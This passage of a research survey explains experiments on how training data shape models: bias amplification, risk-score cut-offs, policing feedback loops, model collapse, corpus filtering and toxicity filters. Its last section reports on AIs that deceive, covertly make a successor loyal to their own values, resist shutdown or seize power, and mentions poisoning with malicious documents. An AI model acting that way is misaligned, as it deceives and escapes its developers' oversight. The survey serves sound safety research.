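Bias in the predictions was generally strongest when angry and sad faces were skewed in opposite directions, and weakest when a group was scarce across all emotions. This makes sense, because a model can use gender as a shortcut for predicting emotion if all the happy faces are women, but not if women are equally scarce among happy, angry and sad faces.

Across all the experiments, the strength of the link between group and emotion in the data had a rank correlation of 0.53 to 0.70 with seven measures of bias in the predictions. For measures of how scarce a group was, the correlation stayed below 0.15 in absolute value. This low figure understates the effect of scarcity, because two-thirds of the datasets had a stereotyped bias, which raised or lowered the models' bias whether or not any group was scarce. When Dominguez-Catena and colleagues looked only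 at the experiment on scarcity, the correlation between scarcity and one measure, which compares how well a model recognises the same emotion in different groups, reached 0.83.

The stereotyped datasets also raised the models' error rate, by up to 5% in the experiments on gender. Another model predicted each person's gender and race from the photograph, so the group labels are estimates.

Scarcity matters more when members of a group look different from other people in ways that affect the task. In *Gender Imbalance in Medical Imaging Datasets Produces Biased Classifiers for Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect diseases from chest X-rays, using training sets in which women made up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the patients. The networks did worse on whichever sex was missing. Even when the smaller group made up a quarter of the data, average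 performance on it was significantly lower than with balanced data.

In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray Diagnosis?*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested whether the gaps in performance between the sexes arise because breast tissue can obscure the lungs. They again varied the share of women in the data, and also cropped the breasts out of the images. Neither cropping nor balancing the data removed the gaps. The networks' performance on each sex also differed between two large public collections of X-rays, which suggests that the way hospitals gathered or labelled the images may have contributed. Larrazabal and colleagues had shown that imbalance is enough to cause a gap, but it was not the only cause of the gaps in these data.

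### Bias that depends on settings chosen after training

In all these experiments, changing the data changed the bias. Researchers can also hold the trained model fixed and change only how they use it. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) did this with diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The user can choose the number of steps and the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the process pushes the picture towards the requested category.

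In one dataset, each handwritten digit has its own background colour in 90% of the pictures, so a model that copied the data faithfully would give 90% of its digits their usual colour. The share was below 90% when the model generated images in few steps and above 90% when it used many. Raising the guidance scale also increased the share from below 90% to above it. The same trained model could therefore reduce or amplify the planted bias, depending on these two settings.

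They then asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for "A portrait photo of a lawyer", using between 6 and 250 steps. The share of men in the pictures rose with the number of steps, from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women fell from about one in 20 to one in 77. Image quality stopped improving after a modest number of steps, while the share of men kept rising, so a user could reduce the bias by using fewer steps, with little loss of quality.

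Roos and colleagues suggest that taking few steps introduces numerical errors, which push some pictures towards rarer results. The evidence is mixed. In the experiments on digits, the number of steps mattered only if the sampler added fresh noise during sampling, but Stable Diffusion showed the effect without added noise.

Classifiers have a comparable setting, the cut-off that turns a probability into a yes or a no. Wang and Russakovsky changed only the cut-offs of a model that labels objects in photographs, and its bias amplification on the 2017 measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001, a better result than the correction proposed with the measure achieved.

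Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, work out how much a cut-off adds. In their example, a company has hired 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male ones, and a model that knows only an applicant's gender predicts who will be hired. With a cut-off at 50%, it rejects every woman and accepts every man. They split the resulting gap into two parts:

gap in decisions = gap in probabilities + gap in rounding

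The effect of rounding is the decision (1 or 0) minus the probability, which is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for each man and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for each woman, a difference of 0.98. So of the 100-point gap in decisions, 2 points come from the company's past hiring and 98 from the cut-off. Rounding can also hide a gap. If the probabilities were 60% for one group and 90% for the other, the company would accept everyone.

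### A risk score that became more skewed

This split helps explain a result from criminal justice. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 10, whether a defendant will reoffend. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) divided 60,789 COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, into high and low risk, and trained a logistic regression to predict the rating. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be rated high risk in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions.

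The label in this experiment is the COMPAS score, not whether the person was arrested again. The result therefore shows that a simple model trained to imitate COMPAS exaggerates the disparity in COMPAS's ratings. The experiment does not measure how much COMPAS itself exaggerates the disparity in arrests, although Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that COMPAS probably does exaggerate it.

They also attribute 20.58% of the bias in the predictions to the model and the rest to the data. But the bias rose by 0.1066, from 0.518 (1 − 0.482) in the data to 0.6245 in the predictions, and that increase is about 17% of the bias in the predictions. The 20.58% figure comes from dividing the increase by the bias in the data instead.

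A cut-off alone can produce a shift of this kind. Suppose each defendant has one of two kinds of record. The first carries a 70% chance of a high rating and the second a 10% chance, regardless of race. If half of the Black defendants and 15% of the others have the first kind, 40% and 19% of them will get high ratings, a ratio of 0.475. A model that estimates these chances exactly and predicts "high" when the chance is above 50% will give that rating to 50% of the Black defendants and 15% of the others, a ratio of 0.30. The disparity is larger even though the model adds no bias to the estimates and is given no information about race.

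The cut-off probably explains all or nearly all of the shift in the real data too. An ordinary logistic regression that includes race as an input gives each group an average probability equal to the group's actual rate in the data used to fit it. If Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's model was like this, its probabilities would have had the same ratio as the data, about 0.48, and rounding must have caused the shift. A penalty on the weights or a separate test set would make the match slightly less exact. If race was not an input, the average probabilities would probably have understated the disparity, because Black people received scores 12% to 19% higher than others with similar characteristics. Rounding would then have increased the disparity even more.

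Plecko and Bareinboim's analysis of data from the same county supports this reading. They applied a 50% cut-off to predicted probabilities of reoffending and found that the cut-off contributed markedly to the racial gap, both directly and through other characteristics such as prior offences. A court that used the probabilities instead would avoid this part of the gap but keep any bias in the labels.

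### From planted to natural bias

Wang and colleagues also measured how much a model amplified a bias they had not planted. They trained a small language model to give 0, 1 or 2 points to short written answers in a California science test. Each of the five questions they used had about 200,000 answers, roughly 30,000 of them by students still learning English. To imitate a smaller test, they trained on only 1% of the training data, which left 5 to 26 top-scoring answers by English learners per question.

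English learners got the top score less often than other students, and the model widened this gap on all five questions, by 3.4% to 9.0% of its original size, or about 1.2 percentage points on average. The model can widen the gap by wrongly failing to give English learners the top score more often than other students, or by wrongly giving it to other students more often.

Adding more of the scarce answers did not always help. With 20 more real top-scoring answers by English learners, amplification fell from 0.0097 to 0.0025 on one question but rose from 0.0156 to 0.0170 on another. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite other students' top answers in the style of English learners. These synthetic answers eliminated the amplification on the first question but did not help on the second. Scores varied a lot between training runs, and the improvement was statistically significant on only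 some questions.

The amplification on the science test was much smaller than the 0.2 that a model relying only on inversion would show at ε = 0.3. Planted biases are often extreme, because researchers want an effect they can detect. They are also simpler than natural ones. Inverting an image of a shoe doesn't change the shoe, whereas learning English as an additional language affects how a student writes the answer that the model has to score. Natural groups usually differ in many ways, so a developer can't remove the link by changing one feature.

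The studies also differ in their labels. Hall and colleagues knew what every picture showed, but Wang and colleagues had to treat the human scores as correct, so their measure could not detect markers undervaluing English learners' answers. An experiment that plants a bias in correctly labelled data cannot show how often real labels are wrong in this way.

In large web datasets, even the starting level of bias may be unknown. Roos and colleagues could not say whether Stable Diffusion had amplified the share of male lawyers, because they had no reliable figure for that share in the training data. Counting pictures with "lawyer" in the caption would not provide one, because captions often contain details that a short prompt leaves out. According to earlier work they discuss, this mismatch accounts for much, but not all, of the gender amplification observed in the model.

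A planted bias can show that a link of a certain strength is enough to change a model's predictions. Whether a similar link caused a particular model's behaviour depends on what its real training data contain.

### Predictions that decide where the data come from

A single round of training also doesn't show what happens when people act on the predictions. In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated this for predictive policing. They took the algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold software for deciding where to send patrols, and ran it on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the records were concentrated in a few mostly non-white, low-income areas. The algorithm would have sent patrols to these areas, targeting Black people at about twice the rate of white people.

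Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers find 20% more crime in the places they are sent to. Each day's extra records went into the data for the next prediction. The algorithm assigned an increasingly high probability to the same areas having the most crime, although drug use in the simulation had not changed.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) explain why such a loop does not correct itself in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. They model the police records of two neighbourhoods, A and B, as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each neighbourhood:

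1. Each day, the police draw a ball and patrol the neighbourhood it stands for.
2. If the patrol finds a crime, they put the ball back with another of the same colour. Otherwise they just put it back.
3. The next day they draw from the updated urn.

Suppose crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods, but the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B. Neighbourhood A gets 60% of the patrols and, on average, 60% of the new balls. A's expected share stays at 60% however much data the police collect, so the original error never averages out.

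If crime rates differ, the result is worse. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 30% of the time in A and 20% of the time in B, and each starts with 50 balls. A fair allocation by crime rate would send 60% of the patrols to A. In the urn, A's share passes 60% and keeps rising until nearly all patrols go to A, because A gains balls both from having more crime and from having more patrols. Ignoring chance, when the number of balls for B grows by a factor of x, the number for A grows by a factor of x^1.5. When B has 500 balls, after about 7,350 patrols, A has about 1,580, or 76% of the total.

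As a simple correction, Ensign and colleagues propose making a crime count for less if the police were already likely to patrol where they found it. When a patrol finds a crime in A, they add a ball for A with a probability equal to B's current share of the urn. For a crime in B, they use A's share. If A has 80% of the balls, it gets 80% of the patrols, but only 20% of the crimes found there add a ball, while B gets 20% of the patrols and 80% of its discovered crimes add one. The two effects cancel, so new balls arrive in proportion to the crime rates, and the urn settles at 60% for A.

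Residents' reports of crime do not depend on where the patrols go. These reports slow the runaway effect, but in this model they cannot stop it completely unless the police also correct for their own patrols. The correction accounts only for where officers look, so it would not help if officers were more likely to record an offence in one neighbourhood than in the other.

### Models that label their own training data

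In the policing loop, predictions determine which facts enter the data. Predictions can also enter the data directly, for example when people tag their photographs with a model and its developer later collects the tags from the web. Taori and Hashimoto ran three experiments to test their limit on the resulting drift.

The first experiment used pictures of animals and vehicles, half of them dogs. It began with 50,000 pictures and added 5,000 in each of 90 rounds. The share of pictures the model called dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when it labelled 80% of the new pictures, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half of them. Overall accuracy improved because the dataset was growing, so a developer would probably consider the updates worthwhile.

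In Taori and Hashimoto's second experiment, the model had to name activities and the people doing them. For activities in which women made up 70% of the people in the data, the first model already predicted women 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that share reached 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. For activities that mostly showed men, the model increasingly predicted men.

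Their formula predicts the difference. The first model's error is 20 points, and the formula multiplies it by 5 when the model supplies 80% of the labels. That gives a limit of 100 points, but 70% is only 30 points below the maximum. Human labels can dilute the model's errors, but not if each new model adds errors this large.

The animal classifier stayed stable even though, like the model in the example of nurses and doctors, it always chose the most likely answer. A network that fits all its training labels, including those of ambiguous pictures, behaves a little like a program that copies the label of the most similar training picture. Over many ambiguous pictures, its answers appear in roughly the same proportions as the training labels, as if it were sampling them.

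The third experiment applied this to text. A small language model, GPT-2, completed sentences from the web, and 80% of the new examples in each round were its own completions. Taori and Hashimoto generated these with either nucleus sampling, which draws each next token at random from the likely ones, or beam search, which looks for a continuation with a high overall probability. As a sign of repetitive text, they counted quotation marks, which averaged 0.1 per human completion. The average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which exceeded the limit the formula gave.

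Amplification sometimes made harmful output less common. Of the completions people had written, 23% were toxic, compared with 14.5% of those from the first models. Beam search widened this gap by lowering the models' rate to 11.5%, while nucleus sampling left it unchanged.

To test their explanation, they trained the beam-search model for five times as long, so that it fitted its training text almost perfectly. The final number of quotation marks dropped from 5.7 to 0.8, which supports the explanation. But deliberate overfitting has drawbacks as a remedy, because the text became less coherent and the rate at which the model repeated memorised text rose from 11% to 25%.

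### Training on generated text

A loop in which models learn from earlier models' output can also reduce the variety in the data. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every 1,000 sentences, and a simple model learns phrases by counting them. If it writes 1,000 sentences, the phrase has a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of appearing in none of them. A second model trained only on those sentences would then give the phrase a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain could recover it. Rare material, which can include minority dialects and uncommon facts, disappears first.

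In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) used the term "model collapse" for the deterioration of models trained on earlier models' output. They fine-tuned a small language model on encyclopedia articles, had it generate a replacement dataset, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. In one example, the ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the models deteriorated much less.

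Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the web does not delete its old pages each time someone releases a model. They compared replacing the data in each round with adding to them. For linear regression they could calculate the result exactly. If every round replaces the data, the test error after n rounds is n times the error of the first model. If every round adds an equal batch to the existing data, the error is multiplied by

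1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is 10 times the original with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation. Each new batch is a smaller part of the total, so its errors matter less. Their experiments with language models and with generators of images and molecules showed the same contrast, although the exact formula applies only to the regression.

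Even when the damage is limited, generated data can still be worse than real data. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues prove, also for a form of regression, that the error eventually stops falling as the dataset grows if a fixed share of the data is synthetic and differs in quality from the real data. This can happen even when the share is small. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues point out that researchers have used "model collapse" to mean eight different things, from a slight loss of performance to complete failure. They argue that the most catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, such as throwing away all the real data.

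By 2026, developers were deliberately training on generated text, as Anthropic does with Claude's conversations and rankings. Most of the simulations above add a model's outputs without selecting them, so their results do not apply directly to this practice. Selection can remove bad outputs before the next model learns from them, but if the ranking favours one style or point of view, it adds a skew that more sampling will not reduce.

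## Experiments on selecting and cleaning text for language models

Developers of language models discard most of the text they collect. To learn how removing particular text affects a model, researchers compare models trained with and without it, mostly on how well they predict new text and answer test questions. Researchers also study how the choice of text affects a model's honesty or values.

### From a web crawl to a training corpus

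Few developers publish enough for outsiders to follow the whole process, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, released the data and code for every stage of its Olmo 3 models. The team began with 252.6 billion documents that Common Crawl had collected between 2013 and 2024 (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). Web pages supplied about three-quarters of the final training text, and most of the rest was academic papers and code. The table gives the approximate share of the original web documents that each step removed.

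| Step | What it removes | Share of original documents |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | Spam and adult sites | 0.9% |
| Length | Very short and very long documents | 40.4% |
| Symbols | Documents with too few letters and digits | 22.1% |
| Repetition | Documents that repeat themselves | 12.5% |
| Line clean-up | Documents with little left after deleting lines such as "items in cart" | 2.8% |
| Language | Documents not recognised as English | 2.4% |
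| Sentences | Documents with few sentences or many odd ones | 3.7% |
| Exact copies | All but one copy of each document | 10.3% |
| Near copies | All but the latest version | 1.2% |
| Quality and topic | Low-scoring documents and surplus topics | 2.6% |

About one document in 80 remained. Simple rules removed most of the others in a first round of cleaning that cost only about $11,300 in computer time. Selection by quality and topic then removed two-thirds of the documents that reached it, which looks minor in the table because so little text was left by then.

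The order of the steps also affects the share that each one removes. The language filter removed only 2.4% because it ran late, after other rules had probably removed many foreign-language pages. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), an English filter applied directly to raw Common Crawl text removed 72% of the tokens.

In the last step, the Olmo team sorted the documents into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 tiers by quality score. They discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of each topic and used the top 5% up to seven times. To decide how much of each topic to include, they trained many models of only 30 million parameters on different mixtures and estimated which mixture would do best on a set of tests.

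The chosen mixture contained much more science and software than the web does. It improved predictions on most of 54 tasks but made them slightly worse on 13. Performance also depended on which tests the mixture was tuned for. A mixture tuned for programming had a lower loss on code than one tuned for answering questions (0.481 against 0.535), but a higher loss on the questions (0.986 against 0.972).

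### Finding copies

A program finds exact copies by calculating a short code from each document's text and looking for matching codes. Two-thirds of the documents that had passed the earlier rules were exact copies of others, partly because crawlers repeatedly visit the same pages.

Near copies, such as the same news story on two websites with different headers, are harder to find than exact copies. The usual measure of similarity, J, is the number of short word sequences that occur in both documents divided by the number that occur in either. If each version of the story has 1,000 distinct sequences and they share 900, J is 900/1,100, or about 0.82.

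Comparing every pair of 12.8 billion documents would take about 80 billion billion comparisons. The Olmo team therefore used MinHash, a method that finds likely pairs without comparing them all:

1. Give every possible sequence of five tokens a random number, and record the smallest number that occurs in each document. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability J.
2. Repeat this with 286 different random numberings, arranged in 26 groups of 11.
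3. Treat two documents as possible copies if all 11 numbers match in at least one group.

The chance of flagging a pair is therefore

1 − (1 − J¹¹)²⁶

which is 90% when J is 0.8 but only 9% when J is 0.6. The team then measured the similarity of the flagged documents more carefully and kept the most recent version of each. A further pass looked for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, such as page footers. It removed 14% of the text but hardly any whole documents.

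Removing copies also destroys useful information about how often each document appeared. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), Fang, Pouransari and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on different samples of a filtered web corpus and averaged each model's scores on 22 tasks. The average was 34.1 for a sample that kept documents together with all their copies, and 41.7 for a random sample taken after the copies were removed. It reached 45.8 when they kept one copy of each document that had appeared at least seven times and dropped everything else.

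Documents that appear often on the web tend to be better, although a model gains little from seeing every copy. The Olmo team cite this result but removed the copies anyway, then repeated the documents that their quality classifier rated highly.

### What a quality score measures

Developers build a quality classifier by choosing a set of documents they consider good, adding a sample of ordinary web text, and training a simple model to tell the two apart. The classifier then scores every document in the corpus by how likely it is to have come from the good set. The good examples for Olmo 3 were mostly explanations and conversations, including chats between people and chatbots and answers from a Reddit forum where users explain things in simple terms.

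If the two sets are equally large and the classifier is perfect, the score is

score = g / (g + w)

where g is how common documents of that kind are in the good set and w is how common they are in ordinary web text. "Quality" therefore depends on which examples the developers chose, and this affects whose writing the filter removes.

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a filter works by finding text that resembles the good set, as many developers assume. They trained models of 350 million parameters on the top-scoring fraction of a web corpus, using several good sets. Stricter filters generally helped the models answer school science questions. If the filtered text had come to resemble the good set, the models should also have become better at predicting the good set. With most good sets, these predictions improved at first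 but got worse as the filter became very strict. In two cases, they ended up worse than those of a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

The formula explains this. Suppose news reports make up 10% of both the good set and the web, while worked physics problems make up 1% of the good set and 0.1% of the web. News scores 0.5 and physics scores 0.91. A filter that keeps only scores above 0.9 drops the news, although news is ten times as common as physics in the good set. In effect, the filter also removes the parts of the good set that look like ordinary web text, which may well be the weakest parts of that set.

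To check this, Nait Saada and colleagues divided one good dataset into ten groups by score. As the filter became stricter, the models steadily improved at predicting the top group and became much worse at predicting the bottom one. They conclude that filtering works mainly by removing bad text and that developers should not expect it to find a small "golden" subset.

Another of their comparisons is harder to interpret. They built a large good set from the top 20% of the web and used it as the reference for a second filter, which kept only the top 1%. A model trained on the second selection reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the good set. They take this as evidence that filtering can improve on good data. But the second filter was also much stricter, and stricter filters had usually raised scores in their earlier experiments.

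They also propose a more demanding test of quality, in which training on the cleaner data must give better predictions even on the dirtier data. Text with shuffled words mostly passed this test, since models trained on less shuffled text often did better on heavily shuffled text too. Text ranked by a quality classifier did not pass, which suggests that the classifier's scores reflect style and subject more than general quality.

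### Why the best dataset depends on scale

Developers usually compare filters on small models because training a large one can cost millions of dollars. This only works if the best dataset for a small model is also the best for a large one. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, tested this with QualityPajama, a collection of 23 datasets made from the same web corpus. Fourteen are filtered in different ways, and most of the other nine mix web pages with versions that a language model rewrote, for example as textbook chapters. They trained over 2,000 models, with between 100 million and 8 billion parameters, and fitted a scaling law to the results for each dataset:

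Loss = A/D^α + B/N^β + E

Here D is the number of training tokens and N is the number of parameters. The first term is the extra loss that comes from having limited data, and it shrinks as D grows. The second is the extra loss from having a limited model. E is what would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited model, because nobody can predict every next word. The coefficients A and B set how large the first two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink. (The paper's fitted values use A and α for model size and B and β for data.)

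If cleaning changes only the coefficients, a dataset with a smaller data term keeps that advantage at every scale. If it also changes the exponents, the order can reverse. Suppose the data term is 100/D^0.2 for one dataset and 1,000/D^0.3 for another. With 1 billion tokens, the terms are 1.58 and 2.00, so the first dataset looks better. The terms are equal at 10 billion tokens, and at 100 billion they are 0.63 and 0.50. A developer who tested only with 1 billion tokens would choose the worse dataset for training on 100 billion.

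Ardalani and colleagues found that cleaning changed both the coefficient and the exponent of the data term in the formula fitted to a model's loss. In one set of fits, applying a series of filters and then removing exact copies cut the coefficient from 1,537 to 157. A smaller coefficient lowers the loss, but the exponent also fell, from 0.23 to 0.16, so doubling the data would shrink the term by only 10% instead of 15%. The curves for different datasets often crossed. The best choice of dataset also depended on whether the developer was short of data, computing power or room for a larger model.

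Removing exact copies reduced the data by only 17%, but according to the fitted curves, a model could then reach the same loss with a hundredth of the computing. For a computing budget like that of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the estimated best number of tokens per parameter differed between datasets by a factor of up to 182.

These estimates are far less certain than the finding that the curves differ. The Llama budget is nearly 20,000 times larger than any training run on the filtered datasets could have been. The standard formula also fitted poorly when the test text differed from the training text. In 59% of cases it put E close to zero, which would mean a large enough model could predict text almost perfectly. Ardalani and colleagues repeated the analysis with a method that prevents this and found the same general trends.

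### Whether large models need filters

If the best dataset depends on scale, a large enough model might do best with no filter. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto tested this on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and five filtered versions of it. The mildest filters checked for English text, repetition or common English words, and each kept between 28% and 50% of the tokens. A stricter filter combined these checks with similar rules and kept 13%. The strictest also removed duplicates and used a quality classifier, and kept 2%.

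They trained models of several sizes on each version, often for many passes, and measured each model's loss on three collections of cleaned or educational text. When computing was limited, training on the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. A model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of ever doing better when trained on the unfiltered text than on four of the five filtered versions. But models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best when trained on the unfiltered text, so the messy text had helped them predict clean text.

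The strictest version contained only about 14 million tokens, so models trained on it might have done badly just because it was so small. Mohri and colleagues therefore enlarged it to 100 million tokens, more than the next strictest version had, but models trained on the unfiltered sample still did better.

They then deliberately added junk text. Documents made of random letters did little harm to the larger models. Extra web documents with their words shuffled helped the 330-million-parameter model after enough training, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as normal text. Even then, they expected the shuffled text to help eventually. A shuffled sentence about Paris may still have "Paris" near "France", so a model can learn something from it.

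Their explanation is that a large model has room to learn the junk separately. They prove this for a simple linear model that has to learn several patterns from inputs that do not overlap. If the model has room for r patterns, its extra error is the sum of the squared strengths of the patterns that do not fit:

extra error = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

If a model can learn only three patterns, a junk pattern will displace a useful one that is weaker. This doesn't happen when the model has enough capacity to learn all the patterns.

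This argument does not cover false statements that look like true ones. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model would learn the wrong capital of France if enough of its training documents gave it as Copenhagen. Filtering helps in such cases if it removes a larger share of the wrong documents than of the right ones. Suppose 90% of the documents that answer a question are right, and a filter keeps half of the right ones and a quarter of the wrong ones. About 95% of the remaining documents are then right. If the filter kept half of each, the share would stay at 90% and the model would have less text to train on.

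To see how common such errors are, they used a language model to check web documents against exam questions in four subjects. Documents that supported the correct answer were at least 12 times as common as those that contradicted it. This was a brief check of academic subjects, and the ratio could be much lower for topics that many people are misinformed about.

The experiment used far less text than developers use, so the researchers repeated it with samples of up to 10 billion tokens. Larger samples needed more training before the unfiltered text did better. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through the smallest sample but ten through the largest. The researchers extended this trend to a pool of 240 trillion tokens and predicted that unfiltered text would overtake the version that kept 13% at about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times the largest training run they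 cite. The prediction is uncertain because the pool is 24,000 times larger than any they tested. They made no prediction for the strictest filter.

Fang and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. They compared one pass through a lightly filtered corpus with ten passes through its best tenth, as ranked by a quality classifier, so that both models saw the same number of tokens. The repeated text gave better results at every budget they tested, but they had to increase weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small and discourages memorisation. Models with 12.6 billion parameters scored 0.489 after ten passes with the normal penalty and 0.523 with twice the penalty. A single pass through fresh text of the same quality did better still, at 0.550.

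The two results are compatible because computing was scarce in one study and text in the other. Fang and colleagues had enough lightly filtered text to train their models in a single pass, so they had to choose which text to use their limited computing on. Mohri and colleagues trained their models repeatedly on a small pool of text until more passes stopped helping, which makes discarding any of it a greater loss. Fang and colleagues themselves expected that if data were much scarcer than computing, repeating the lightly filtered corpus a few times would work better than repeating its best tenth many times.

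The Olmo team compared their method, which repeats the best text most and uses mediocre text sparingly, with simple cut-offs that kept only the top 50%, 30%, 10% or 5% of the text. For models with 1 billion parameters, their method had a loss of 1.000 on question answering, compared with 1.031 for the best cut-off. The advantage was larger for mathematics and code. Filtering still seems worthwhile at current budgets, but a strict cut-off may waste useful text.

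These experiments don't show which text produces a well-behaved model. Mohri and colleagues measured only loss and accuracy on three easy sets of questions, and did no fine-tuning. A model that predicts text better may still be more likely to insult a user or repeat a falsehood. Their sample also dates from before 2023, so it contains little of the AI-generated text that has since spread across the web.

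### When one language has better text than another

A model trained on two languages often does worse in one of them than a model trained on that language alone. Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, show that unequal quality between the training text in the two languages is also an important cause, in addition to the usual explanations of the amount of text and the difficulty of learning both languages.

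The first models had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on ordinary web text in English, French or both. On six sets of general-knowledge and common-sense questions in English, the English model scored 56.3% and the bilingual one 53.5%. In French, the bilingual model did slightly better than the French one.

This comparison cannot separate the effect of language from the effect of quality, because the English and French documents were different. The researchers therefore translated English documents into French, so that both halves of the training data had the same content. When all the text was of high quality, the bilingual model came within 1 percentage point of the model trained on one language. Mixing good and poor text within a single language also lowered scores by less than a point. Mixing both languages and quality lowered English scores by about 2 points, and using only poor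 text lowered them much more.

Language itself still had some effect. After a shorter training run, the bilingual model was 2 to 2.5 points behind even with good text in both languages, so it needed longer to learn both. On a Chinese exam, models trained on good Chinese web text did better than models trained on English educational text translated into Chinese, probably because the English text covered fewer of the exam's topics.

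Many languages lack a large collection of good text for training a quality classifier. Seto and colleagues trained theirs on English examples only, using a system that represents sentences with similar meanings similarly in any language, and used it to filter French, German and Chinese text. This improved models trained on a single language by 2% to 4% and reduced the gap between them and the bilingual models to 1%. However, the method applies an English idea of good writing to every language, and the benchmarks may not show what this removes.

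### Removing toxic text

Developers also filter text to stop a model from producing insults and threats. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) was an early systematic study of the side effects of such filtering. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on corpora that differed in age, sources and filtering. Quality filters improved results on most tasks even though they left less text. Toxicity filters made the models less likely to produce toxic text but worse at many other tasks, including recognising toxic text.

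When the researchers instead removed the least toxic documents, they produced the models that were best at recognising toxicity. A company that wants a model to moderate a forum may therefore need to keep toxic text in the training data, even though it would never want the model to write such text.

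## Experiments on how training content changes a language model's conduct

The toxicity filters that Longpre and colleagues tested changed how politely a model writes. Training text can also affect whether a model deceives its users, gives dangerous advice or tries to avoid being switched off. Some of these effects appear on subjects not covered in the text.

### Stories about AI in pretraining

The web contains a great deal of writing, from science fiction to safety research, about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Researchers call such behavior misaligned when it goes against what a model's developers intend. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on this writing makes a model more likely to choose misaligned actions.

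One experiment compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed documents about AI or hostile thinking machines, about 9% of the pretraining text, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The other two were trained on all the web text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total and took forms such as news reports, research papers and film plots. One model's synthetic documents showed AIs in high-stakes situations choosing the misaligned action, while the other's showed AIs considering that action but choosing the aligned one.

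The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The researchers based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question, and held back the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

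| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect, and that effect carried over to situations the documents did not describe. Documents about misbehaving AIs raised the rate by only 6 points and did not raise it on the held-back questions. A model that picked answers at random would score 50%, so rates of 45% and 51% do not show a firm tendency to misbehave. The fall after filtering is better evidence that existing writing about AI affects models.

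Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same fine-tuning, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. Developers may not need to add such documents from the start. After fine-tuning, a model trained on them only in the last 1% of pretraining chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for one trained on them throughout. Adding the documents lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

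The researchers had the resources to train each model only once. Their questions also measure which action a model picks from a list, and it may act differently over a long task with real tools.

The amount of text needed to change a model may not grow with the model's size. Souly and colleagues found in October 2025 that a small, near-constant number of malicious documents can affect models of different sizes. Tice and colleagues say it is an open question whether a fixed amount of text would also be enough to shape a larger model's tendencies.

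### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to remove

After fine-tuning, the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model if its earlier training data included many examples of it.

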